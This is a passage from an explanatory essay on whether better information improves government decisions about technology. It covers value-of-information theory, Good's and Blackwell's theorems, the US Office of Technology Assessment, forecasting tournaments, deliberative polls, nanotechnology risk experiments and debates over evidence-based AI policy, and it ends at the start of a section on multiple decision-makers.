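# Does better information improve institutional decisions about technology?

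## What information is supposed to do for a decision

Governments often have to make choices about a technology before anyone knows how it will turn out. For example, a ministry licenses a pesticide, a legislature funds a new kind of reactor, or a city lets a company test driverless cars. Over the past half-century, many governments have tried to improve these choices by commissioning expert studies, running forecasting contests and convening panels of ordinary citizens. They assumed that better-informed institutions make better decisions. The same assumption supports the hope that AI systems able to forecast and analyse will improve how governments handle advanced AI.

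The assumption that better information improves decisions seems reasonable, but it combines several claims. An accurate study can go unread. An official can read it, believe it, and still do what she had already planned. Or she can change her decision because of it and end up worse off. Any test of the assumption has to distinguish these cases.

### Offices, contests and panels

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, done for a legislature or government. Staff and outside experts collect the research, work out what each option would probably lead to, and generally leave the choice to politicians. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995. Denmark's parliament set up an independent Board of Technology. According to *Deliberation may improve decision-making*, Rethink Priorities' review of research on citizen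 deliberation, the board established the consensus conference, a type of citizen panel for questions that are both technically and morally complicated.

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give numerical probabilities for future events and organisers score them on accuracy. CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a report from a Washington security think tank, describes how the organisers then combine the individual forecasts, weighting each one, into a crowd forecast that tends to beat individuals, experts included. US intelligence agencies backed a large series of these contests between 2011 and 2015. (A prediction market arrives at a similar number through trade: people buy and sell a contract that pays out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability.)

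The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new technology will prove harmful. If it does, her score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, her score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. One who believes 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she states 30%, and 0.30 if she rounds it down to zero. A single score is weak evidence of accuracy, because an event with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Organisers therefore average scores over many questions.

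A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. Europolis, one of the larger examples, brought together voters from all 27 countries then in the European Union for a three-day meeting before a European Parliament election. Electricity companies in Texas used the method in the 1990s to plan their energy supply. Such a poll partly shows a government what people would want if they knew more, which neither a study nor a forecast can do. According to Rethink Priorities, most deliberative bodies have had no direct part in the decisions they discussed.

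### From information to result

For information to improve a result, someone has to produce it, and it has to be accurate. It must reach the decision-maker in time, and that person must believe it. The belief must change the choice, and the new choice must turn out better than the old one would have. If any of these steps fails, the information does not improve the result.

Meteorologists have studied this problem in unusual detail, because they issue forecasts every day and can ask people how they used them. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated three things people mean by a good forecast: that it matches what the forecaster thinks, that it matches the weather, and that it leaves someone who used it better off. Murphy counts only the third as value. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from Murphy's point that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value"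 and acquire it by influencing what users decide.

An accurate forecast can deliver only a small part of its potential benefit. Pilli-Sihvola, Nurmi and colleagues (2016), in *Innovations in weather services as a crucial building block*, estimated the losses for warnings of dangerous road conditions, drawing mainly on driver surveys from Finland and Belgium. Forecasters predict about 92% of the very bad days by the evening before, and the warnings contain what drivers need about 90% of the time. About 62% of drivers see or hear a warning before setting out, 85% of those understand it, and 40% of those who understand it respond. Their responses are about 80% effective at preventing accidents. Multiplied together, these six figures imply that the warnings deliver about 14% of their potential benefit.

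Perrels, Nurmi and Nurmi (2012), in *Weather service chain analysis*, valued that 14% at roughly €36 million a year for Finland and calculated that better accuracy alone could add €3 million at most. Going from 92% to 100% at the first step raises the product of all six figures by less than a tenth, whatever the other five are.

Some of those five figures are uncertain, so the 14% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 40% is a judgement between conflicting surveys, and the roadside interviews behind it missed every driver who had heeded the warning and stayed at home. The 92% ignores false alarms. The conclusion about accuracy does not depend on the exact percentage, because the first step has little room to improve and the later ones have more.

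It doesn't hold for everybody, either. Perrels and colleagues found that professional users such as airlines, ships' navigators and power generators get close to the full possible benefit from forecasts, so for them the priority is improving accuracy. These users receive the forecast routinely, know what it means and have a procedure for acting on it. Much of the disagreement about information in government is about whether ministries are more like these professional users or more like commuters.

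A weak link in the chain from information to decision matters more for a ministry than for a million drivers. When some drivers get a warning and others miss it, only part of the benefit is lost. A government that decides once, about one technology, gets all of the benefit or none. *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain* (Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) says that, for storms and floods, the best possible forecast is "essentially useless" if one of the communication "bridges" between forecaster and user fails.

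### A licensing decision in numbers

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before.

A ministry is deciding whether to license a technology that has a 30% chance of being harmful. Licensing yields +100 if the technology is safe and −200 if it is harmful. Refusing yields 0. Without more information, licensing is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average, which is slightly better than refusing, so the ministry licenses the technology.

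Now an assessment office offers a report that is right 80% of the time, both for safe technologies and for harmful ones. Over 100 technologies of this kind, the verdicts would fall like this:

| | Actually safe | Actually harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "safe" | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Verdict "harmful" | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

After a "safe" verdict, the chance of harm is 6 in 62, about 10%, and licensing is clearly worthwhile. After a "harmful" verdict, it is 24 in 38, about 63%, and the ministry should refuse. A ministry that follows the verdicts therefore licenses 62 of every 100 technologies, 56 of them safe and 6 harmful, for an average result of (56 × 100 − 6 × 200) / 100 = 44. The average without the report was 10, so the report is worth 34.

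The gain of 34 assumes that the ministry always heeds reports. If it heeds them only a quarter of the time, and otherwise licenses as it would have anyway, the gain falls to 8.5. The next table gives the gain for different combinations.

| Report is right | Ministry heeds 25% | Ministry heeds 50% | Ministry heeds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 8.5 | 17 | 34 |
| 95% of the time | 13.4 | 26.8 | 53.5 |
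| Always | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Starting from the top left, raising accuracy to 95% lifts the gain to about 13.4. Doubling the rate of heeding lifts it to 17, more than even an infallible report would achieve at the original rate. Per percentage point, though, the two matter almost equally here, with accuracy adding about 0.33 and heeding 0.34. The difference is that heeding has 75 points left to improve and accuracy has only 20. Improving either one also increases the gain from improving the other, so a ministry that already heeds every report should spend its money on better ones.

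A report must also reach a minimum accuracy before it can improve the decision. Given these payoffs, refusing is better than licensing only when the chance of harm is above one in three. If a report that is right 53% of the time gives a "harmful" verdict, the chance of harm rises from 30% to just under 33%, and the ministry should still license. A report that is right less than about 54% of the time therefore does not help, because neither verdict would change the choice. (The exception is a report that is wrong more than about 54% of the time, which would be useful because the ministry could do the opposite.) The standard economic model of weather forecasts has a similar threshold, which Perrels and colleagues describe as the quality at which a service starts to produce any benefit.

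People can approve of gathering information even when it cannot change the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described to 20 students a doctor who orders a test for a foot infection. The test is so inaccurate that the best course is to give the antibiotic whatever the result. The students rated the decision to order it between 1.15 and 1.40 on a scale from −3 to +3, where 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would be reasonable too. Governments can benefit from this tendency when they commission studies after they have in effect made up their minds.

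In this example, the whole gain comes from the 38 warnings, because only a "harmful" verdict changes what the ministry does. A "safe" verdict leaves its plans as they were. If officials accepted reports that supported their plans and found fault with those that did not, the ministry would heed 62% of the reports it receives but gain nothing, even though that figure would look respectable in a survey of how officials use evidence.

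A similar distinction came up in a trial at the US State Department, though with no suggestion of bad faith. Colombia had suspended the aerial spraying of coca crops in 2015, and the State Department's narcotics bureau had to decide how much to invest in destroying the plants by hand and how much to hold back in case spraying resumed. CNAS and the forecasting company Good Judgment supplied a running estimate of the probability that Colombia would allow spraying again before August 2018. The forecasters and the bureau both thought this unlikely, and the bureau kept its plans. The programme director, Richard Glenn, said in an interview afterwards that a high probability would have led the bureau to cut or shorten its manual programmes.

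If Glenn was right about that, the forecast had value when the bureau signed up for it, because one of the possible answers would have led the bureau to move money. The value of information is an average over all the possible answers, weighted by their probability, including those that did not come. An evaluator who looked only for changed decisions would have recorded a value of zero. But the evidence that the bureau would have acted is one official's account of what he would have done, given to the people who ran the trial.

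In the same trial, Glenn's bureau had precise probabilities but no agreed way to put numbers on what was at stake: the effect on the cocaine trade, its own reputation, and relations with Congress. The licensing example took such values, +100 and −200, as given, but they can determine whether a report is useful. Suppose a second ministry counts a harmful technology as −1,000 instead of −200. It would refuse a licence without a report, and it would still refuse after a "safe" verdict, because 56 × 100 − 6 × 1,000 is negative. The report worth 34 to the first ministry is therefore worth nothing to the second, and better forecasting could not settle which ministry's values are right.

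### What counts as a good decision

Saying that information improved a decision requires some idea of what a good decision is. The most useful definition of decision quality is how good the choice was given what could be known at the time, judged by its reasoning, its fit with the decision-maker's aims and, where they can be shown, its results. Researchers tend to measure only one of these.

Some judge a decision by its process, asking whether the officials considered more than one option, used the relevant facts, and chose in line with their stated goals. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, it fits the organisation's values, it is practical, and it leaves room to change course. An observer can check most of this when the decision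 is made, without waiting years for the consequences. The weakness of this approach is that officials can follow every step while misunderstanding the technology.

Others measure the accuracy of the beliefs behind the choice, by testing what decision-makers know or scoring their probability estimates. This method gives numerical results, and forecasting tournaments rely on it. But it doesn't show whether more accurate beliefs change decisions, since officials whose Brier scores improve may keep making the same choices.

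Decisions can also be judged by their results, which are what the public cares about, but results depend partly on luck. In the licensing example, a ministry that does everything right still licenses six harmful technologies in every hundred it considers, and critics will say of each that the ministry should have known. Baron and Hershey showed how strong that reaction is. Their students read about a surgeon who decided to perform a heart bypass. The operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8% risk of killing him. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average on a seven-point scale when the patient lived, and −0.05 when he died. They had every fact the surgeon had, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision, and participants who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations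 of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the same bias.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. When outsiders can't find out what the decision-makers knew, a disaster is a fair reason to suspect that they decided badly, which is why governments hold inquiries after space shuttle accidents. Results also become informative over a long run of similar decisions, as a poker player's winnings do over thousands of hands. Big decisions about technology are usually secretive enough for a disaster to justify suspicion, but too rare to provide a long run of results.

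These measures can disagree about the same case, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept* compares two instruments for scoring decisions and finds that they differ on whether to measure at the moment of choice or after the outcome, and on whether to test what the person knew. Two studies can therefore both report better "decision quality" while measuring different things.

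### The missing comparison

Even if a decision's results were fully known, it would be hard to attribute them to better information. The benefit of the information is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second outcome.

Ministries without the report license all of the same 100 technologies and produce 70 successes and 30 disasters. Ministries that have the report and follow it produce 56 successes, 6 disasters and 38 refusals. The second group does far better on average, 44 against 10. But someone who counted only successes would prefer the first group, and someone who looked at a single ministry could conclude almost nothing, since even an uninformed ministry has a 70% chance of appearing to have chosen well. The refusals are even harder to judge. The ministries were right to refuse 24 of the 38 technologies and wrong to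 refuse 14, but an observer can't tell which are which, because a technology that nobody deploys neither harms nor helps anyone.

Weather services have not worked out how much their information improves decisions, although their case is a relatively easy one. *Socio-economic benefits of weather and climate services in Europe* (Perrels, Frei and colleagues, 2013) collected studies in which the benefits of national weather services were typically three to ten times their costs. Many of those ratios cover a bundle of public and private services, and Perrels and colleagues warn that the contribution of any one product is often hard "if not impossible" to isolate. Hoffmann and colleagues, who are building a database of severe storms, floods and fires, report that exchanges between forecasters and the people who act on warnings are rarely documented. If the effect of information is hard to trace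 for events that recur every year and leave countable damage, it will be harder to trace for a parliament's one-off vote on a new technology.

Several methods can show whether information changed a choice. A ministry can easily write down what it intends to do before it opens a report, then compare that with what it decides afterwards. A deliberative poll does something similar by surveying the same people before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. Stronger evidence comes from giving information to some officials at random and withholding it from others, because the second group shows what officials choose without it. To show that the changed choice was better, researchers would also need to track the results of both groups' choices, over enough similar decisions for luck to average out. That is feasible for mayors choosing among routine programmes, but not for a national decision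 to license a new technology, which a government makes only once.

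## The view that lack of knowledge is what holds decisions back

The most hopeful view of information in government is that institutions choose badly mainly because the people in charge do not know enough. On this view, a legislator who votes for a reactor programme may have sensible aims and care about the public's interests, but does not know that the reactor will not work. If someone tells her in time, she will vote differently. This view has inspired assessment offices, forecasting contests and deliberative polls, and a theorem in decision theory supports it.

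### Why free information should never hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse can estimate its chances from the jockey's name alone or from that and a dozen other facts, and each estimate may be correct for the evidence it uses. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, which proves that a rational decision-maker who can make a free observation never expects to do worse by making it before she chooses. She expects to do better if some possible result would change her choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had all reached versions of this result before Good.

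The example of the ministry that licenses technologies shows why the theorem holds. The table groups the ministry's 100 technologies by the report's verdict, which was right 80% of the time, and shows what the ministry gains from each group.

| | 62 "safe" verdicts | 38 "harmful" verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| License all | 4,400 | −3,400 | 1,000 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each verdict | 4,400 | 0 | 4,400 |

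Without the report, the ministry has to choose one row for both groups, and the best it can get is 1,000. With the report, it can choose the better row in each column. It could still license everything, so it cannot expect to do worse.

The general proof has the same structure. Let V(a, e) be the probability of the result e multiplied by the expected value of the act a once the decider has seen that result. The inequality is then:

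Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e)

The left side is the sum of the values the decider gets by picking the best act for each result, and the right side is the best total she can get from a single act. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

This guarantee applies to the result the decider expects, given her own probabilities. The ministry will still refuse 14 safe technologies because of mistaken warnings, and each time it would have done better without the report. It could also misjudge the report's accuracy. If it believes the verdicts are right 80% of the time when they are no better than coin tosses, following them cuts its average result from 10 to 5.

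Good's proof also depends on several conditions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that this means losing no time or opportunities to get it, as well as spending no money. Gathering it must not alter the situation, as it does in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The decision-maker must revise her probabilities correctly when she sees the result and then choose the act with the highest expected value, and she must be certain in advance that she will do both. Her aims must stay the same throughout.

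Other conditions are more technical. The decider needs exact probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs. Ahmed and Salow argue that it can also fail when she cannot tell exactly what she has observed, as when she glances at a clock face with no markings. The most important condition for governments is that Good's proof has only one decider, while a legislature has hundreds with different aims. Critics of this view start from that difference.

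### When one source is better than another

Good compared having a piece of information with not having it, but a government choosing between two assessment offices needs to compare two sources. The statistician David Blackwell had already provided a way to do this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He counted one source as more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every possible decision, whatever the decision-maker stands to gain or lose.

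Suppose a clerk receives reports that are right 95% of the time. For each one, he rolls a die and reverses the verdict if he gets a six. The reports he passes on are right 80% of the time. No ministry could do better with the clerk's reports than with the originals, since a ministry with the originals could roll the die itself. Blackwell proved that adding noise in this way never helps any decision-maker. He also proved the converse for cases with two possible states, such as "safe" and "harmful": if one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, adding noise to the first can produce the second. Kosenko (2021) credits the general equivalence to Blackwell's 1951 and 1953 papers together.

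Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. One office might catch every harmful technology but also condemn half of the safe ones, while a second office never condemns a safe technology but misses half of the harmful ones. A ministry that counts a harmful technology as −200 averages 35 with the first office and 40 with the second. A ministry that counts it as −1,000 still averages 35 with the first office but gets 0 with the second, because that office's "safe" verdicts are too unreliable to act on. So the better source depends on how heavily the ministry weighs harm.

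### A legislature that had to take things on faith

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress argued that they lacked the knowledge to do their job. Federal spending on research was rising fast, and President Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon. George Miller, the chairman of the House science committee, complained that Congress had to "take a great deal on faith" about the executive branch's technical decisions. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces how this complaint led to the Office of Technology Assessment.

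Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska pointed out in 1963 that the advice Congress did receive often came from interested parties. Committees relied on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Bartlett introduced a bill to create a congressional science office, but it never reached the floor.

Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on research, was worried about the environment and wanted Congress to foresee the effects of new technologies, good and bad, while it could still influence them. He introduced a bill for an assessment office in 1970. When the House debated it in 1972, his Republican colleague Charles Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". He also said that the existing General Accounting Office could not meet this need because it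 examined programmes after Congress had already made its decision.

Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that technology assessment might be impossible. He thought human societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of a technology, even a past one, and he recommended charging polluters a fee instead. Others feared that assessment would turn into regulation, and nicknamed it "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the proposed office would only inform Congress. His reply addressed the fear of regulation but not Ruff's doubt that anyone could produce the information.

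The House passed the bill to create the Office of Technology Assessment by 256 votes to 118, but only after changing who would control the office. The original bill let the president appoint four members of its board. Jack Brooks of Texas calculated that this would in effect give the president a majority, and the House replaced the board with one made up entirely of members of Congress. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science*, the resulting Act was meant to provide "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology. Lack of knowledge was only part of Congress's problem, because the executive branch already knew a great deal and legislators wanted their own experts to check it.

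### Numbers instead of "might"

Legislators with their own experts can still get advice that is too vague to use. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context. Nobody can show that such a forecast was wrong. An expert whose prediction fails can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will.

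Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, argue that the accountability these tournaments create could make political debates less polarised. They think many policy disputes are partly disputes about the future, because people who disagree about interest rates or arms control expect different consequences from the same policy. If both sides state probabilities and an organiser scores them, everyone can see whose expectations were closer to what happened.

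Blackwell's result is another reason to use numbers. An analyst who believes the chance of a coup is 35%, but writes that a coup "might happen", has done something similar to the clerk with the die. Readers cannot recover the number from the phrase. If they had the number, they could always translate it into the phrase themselves, so no rational reader should prefer the phrase.

This would hardly matter if the analyst's extra precision were meaningless. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that many people doubt anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this by rounding probability forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision had contained information.

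Forecasts also had plenty of room to improve. Tetlock had earlier collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and barely beat simple statistical models, if at all. In the tournament that US intelligence agencies began in 2011, his team found that training its forecasters to avoid common biases improved their accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets added about another 10%. The team's best method of combining forecasts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts, across more than 200 questions.

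Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people on opposing sides of a policy debate would also become more careful if they had to compete in a forecasting tournament. Their evidence is that the tournament's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. But those forecasters were trying to be accurate, whereas a minister defending a policy has other concerns. A minister also needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under each available policy, and forecasters in the early tournaments mostly made unconditional ones.

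### What the public would think

Ordinary citizens have less reason to inform themselves than legislators do. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends her evenings studying energy policy gains little. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance", and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) uses his idea to explain why people know so little about major policies. Good's theorem doesn't give these voters a reason to seek out information, because it assumes that getting it takes no time or effort. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that primaries and referendums have given the public more power over decisions without making people think harder about them.

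The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to deal with this problem. It is meant to show what people would think if they had considered a question properly, whereas an ordinary poll shows what they think when they have barely considered it. The organisers bring briefings and experts to the participants and cover the cost of attending. For the first one, in Manchester in 1994, they gave 301 people £50 each and a weekend in a good hotel to discuss crime.

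Some political scientists believed that public opinion would be much the same if voters were informed. They argued that voters use shortcuts to reach the opinions they would hold if they were informed, or that uninformed voters err in opposite directions and their mistakes cancel out. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell disagreed in *Considered Opinions*, noting that about half of Americans cannot correctly say where the two main parties stand on a typical issue. Their new kind of poll could test this by informing a random sample of voters. If shortcuts worked or errors cancelled out, the sample's overall opinion would not change.

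In 2011, Fishkin, Kousser and colleagues gathered 412 California voters for a weekend to discuss 30 proposals for reforming the state's government (*Deliberative Agenda Setting*, 2015). Support for longer terms in the state legislature was 33% when the organisers first contacted the participants, 45% when they arrived and 80% when they left. Many had come to think that legislators who faced re-election every two years spent too much time raising money. Opinion shifted significantly on 21 of the 30 proposals, and the share of correct answers on a knowledge test rose by 18 percentage points.

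Information may not be the only cause of these changes, because participants also spend a weekend thinking unusually hard and listening to people they would not normally meet.

### Evidence for AI policy

The same view has shaped recent arguments about regulating AI. In 2024 the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

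Bommasani and a slightly larger group restated their case in July 2025, this time focusing on how governments could obtain the evidence they lack. They want governments to encourage companies to test models with outside evaluators before release, and to require the largest companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. They also recommend monitoring harms after release and giving independent researchers legal protection, because companies' terms of service can deter them from testing models for dangerous uses.

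They also suggest that governments could agree in advance which evidence would trigger which policy, as some already do for disasters and public spending. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Such a rule would also help ensure that the evidence has some value, since at least one possible finding would change what the government does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but warn that demanding too much of it before regulating can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence.

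By 2025 the two groups agreed on much of what governments should do to learn more. They still disagree about how much a government should do about a serious risk while the evidence is incomplete. Good's theorem cannot settle this, because it applies only when getting information has no drawbacks, and waiting for a study has one if the danger grows in the meantime.

### What the view predicts

Under Good's theorem, a decider's gain from information can be zero. People who think ignorance is the main obstacle to better decisions make the further empirical claim that institutions lack knowledge that would change their choices, and that they would use it if they had it.

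If lack of knowledge is what holds decisions back, giving officials accurate and relevant evidence should change their decisions for the better. The effect should be largest among officials who knew least beforehand. Officials should also accept evidence against their plans as readily as evidence in favour. Not every report should change a decision, because some will support what officials already intend to do.

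The theorem also explains why someone who holds this view might treat a changed choice as an improved one. An official who understands the evidence and keeps the same aims will switch only if another option now looks better by her own standards. Researchers who see her switch could then reasonably conclude that the decision had improved, without waiting years for the results. But they need to know that she read the evidence correctly and was free to act on it.

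The most damaging finding for this view would be that officials often go ahead with their plans even when they understand and believe the evidence against them.

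## The view that interests, values and incentives decide

Many political scientists and economists think a government's choices depend mostly on what the people involved want, what they value, and what earns them rewards or blame. They think better information rarely changes any of these, so they would expect officials to understand the evidence against a plan and carry it out anyway. There are four arguments for this view, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

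### Bargaining, and studies for show

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator setting inflation policy. According to the textbooks, he should first rank everything that matters, such as full employment, reasonable profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. Then he should rate every possible policy by how well it serves those aims.

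Lindblom thought nobody could follow the textbook method of making policy, because there are too many policies to compare and people can't say how much unemployment they would accept in return for lower inflation until they face a particular choice. Administrators instead look at a few options close to the existing policy and bargain until they find one that enough people will accept. Two officials who want a policy for opposite reasons can still agree to adopt it. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concludes that Lindblom's criticism of the textbook method has stood up well.

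If bargaining settles most policies, it is odd that governments commission so many studies. The organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March offered an explanation in *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (1981). They observed that organisations collect far more information than they use, yet ask for more and complain that they don't have enough. They also found that organisations often gather the evidence for a decision after making it.

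Some of this comes from ordinary incentives. The manager who requests a study seldom has to pay for it or do the work. When a project fails, critics ask why nobody studied the risk, but hardly anyone gets into trouble for ordering a study that proved unnecessary. Asking for information also makes an official look like a careful decision-maker. According to Eight to Late (2012), a blog that discusses the paper, the volume of information becomes a measure of competence, even when the decision-maker ignores it.

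But unused information is weaker evidence of a ritual than it seems. The forecast about Colombia was worth having even though it left the State Department's plans unchanged. Feldman and March themselves noted that organisations often watch for surprises with no particular decision in mind, and most of what they find this way will never matter. A ritual can also have real effects, because an official who has to produce evidence for her plan will find it harder to propose one that no respectable study supports.

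Lindblom's argument has limits too. He objected to comprehensive analysis, not to information. An administrator who moves in small steps still needs to know how the last step turned out. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps work only where existing policies are broadly satisfactory and problems change slowly. A government facing a new technology may have no existing policy to adjust.

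### When each side has its own science

An official who needs a study to support her plan can usually find one. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that this would be true even if every scientist were honest and competent. A problem like climate change involves weather, farming, energy, health and economic development, and researchers in each field produce sound findings. These findings can't be combined in a neutral way, so people with different values can each put together a respectable set of facts. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

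Sarewitz's main example is a dispute about maize. In 2001 the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his student David Quist reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the modified crop. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said that Chapela had used the wrong methods throughout and that the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move from crops to weeds, agreed that half of the paper was poor but found the other half well supported. Each side accused the other of serving business or activist interests. Sarewitz thinks they would have disagreed even without those interests, because geneticists learn to focus on controlling a single plant, while ecologists learn to look for unplanned effects on a whole system.

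Even a question whose answer is a whole number can be impossible to settle with better information. In the 2000 US presidential election, the official result in Florida gave George W. Bush a lead of 537 votes, but officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because they seemed to show no choice or more than one. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot. The Supreme Court ended the dispute after 36 days. Sarewitz doubts that a panel of statisticians and engineers could have produced a result as quickly, or one as widely accepted.

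These cases don't prove that research makes disputes worse. Governments pay for research on questions that people are already fighting about, so spending and bitterness would rise together even if the research had no effect. The same problem applies to *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), which points out that the political fight over global warming had grown more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of US government research. Sarewitz did make one testable prediction. In 2004, satellites and weather balloons showed less warming than thermometers on the ground, and he wrote that resolving the discrepancy would not really solve anything. Within a few years, researchers had traced most of it to errors in the satellite and balloon records, and the political dispute continued.

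An experiment can show the effect of information more clearly. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 participants read only a short neutral description. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and better treatments for disease, and another on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated the technology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

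The researchers had also asked about people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with social ranks and want the state to leave markets alone, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility. The average ratings were:

| | Description only | Benefits and risks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
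| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009, reports an experiment in which two groups with opposite values moved in opposite directions after reading the same two paragraphs of information. The groups had given similar ratings without the information. Across all participants, the information seemed to have no effect.

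The experiment also casts doubt on a common argument for educating the public, that learning about a technology makes people favour it. People unfamiliar with nanotechnology gave it an average rating of 2.51 whether or not they had read the extra paragraphs. Among people who read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But those already familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which reading about nanotechnology can't explain. Kahan and colleagues infer that some people have an outlook that makes them both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology.

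The polarisation was modest, however. The informed groups differed by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and each contained only a fraction of the 350 people who read the paragraphs. Participants also answered straight after reading, without the weekend of questions and discussion that a deliberative poll includes.

Also, the participants were members of the public, and officials might behave differently. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, suspect that they do not. They point to Berkeley, California, which in 2006 became the first US government body to regulate nanotechnology. Its hazardous waste director first asked a university what a nanoparticle was. The city learned that scientists barely understood the health effects, and ordered companies to report how they handled the particles. The researchers attribute the order to Berkeley's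 egalitarian politics, but asking for reports is also a sensible response to not knowing much. Experiments on politicians are needed to test whether they show motivated reasoning, which means reading evidence in the way that favours what they already believe.

Kahan's own team provided the best reply to the idea that information must divide people. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a second experiment, in which fictional experts presented the arguments. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When participants saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, the views of people with different values tended to converge. In a third experiment, the researchers described nanotechnology as a profitable way to clean up the environment,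 hoping this would appeal to everybody. But it did not bring the groups together, and talk of reducing other dangers made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

Science also seems to have helped governments reach at least one major agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to cut the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sarewitz replies that the science was unusually simple, because one family of chemicals did most of the damage. Diplomats were also ready to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes it could sell. With this reply, Sarewitz concedes that information can contribute when interests already favor the same decision.

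### When rivals learn the same thing

Good's theorem about free information assumes a single decision-maker. When there are several, true and free information can leave all of them worse off.

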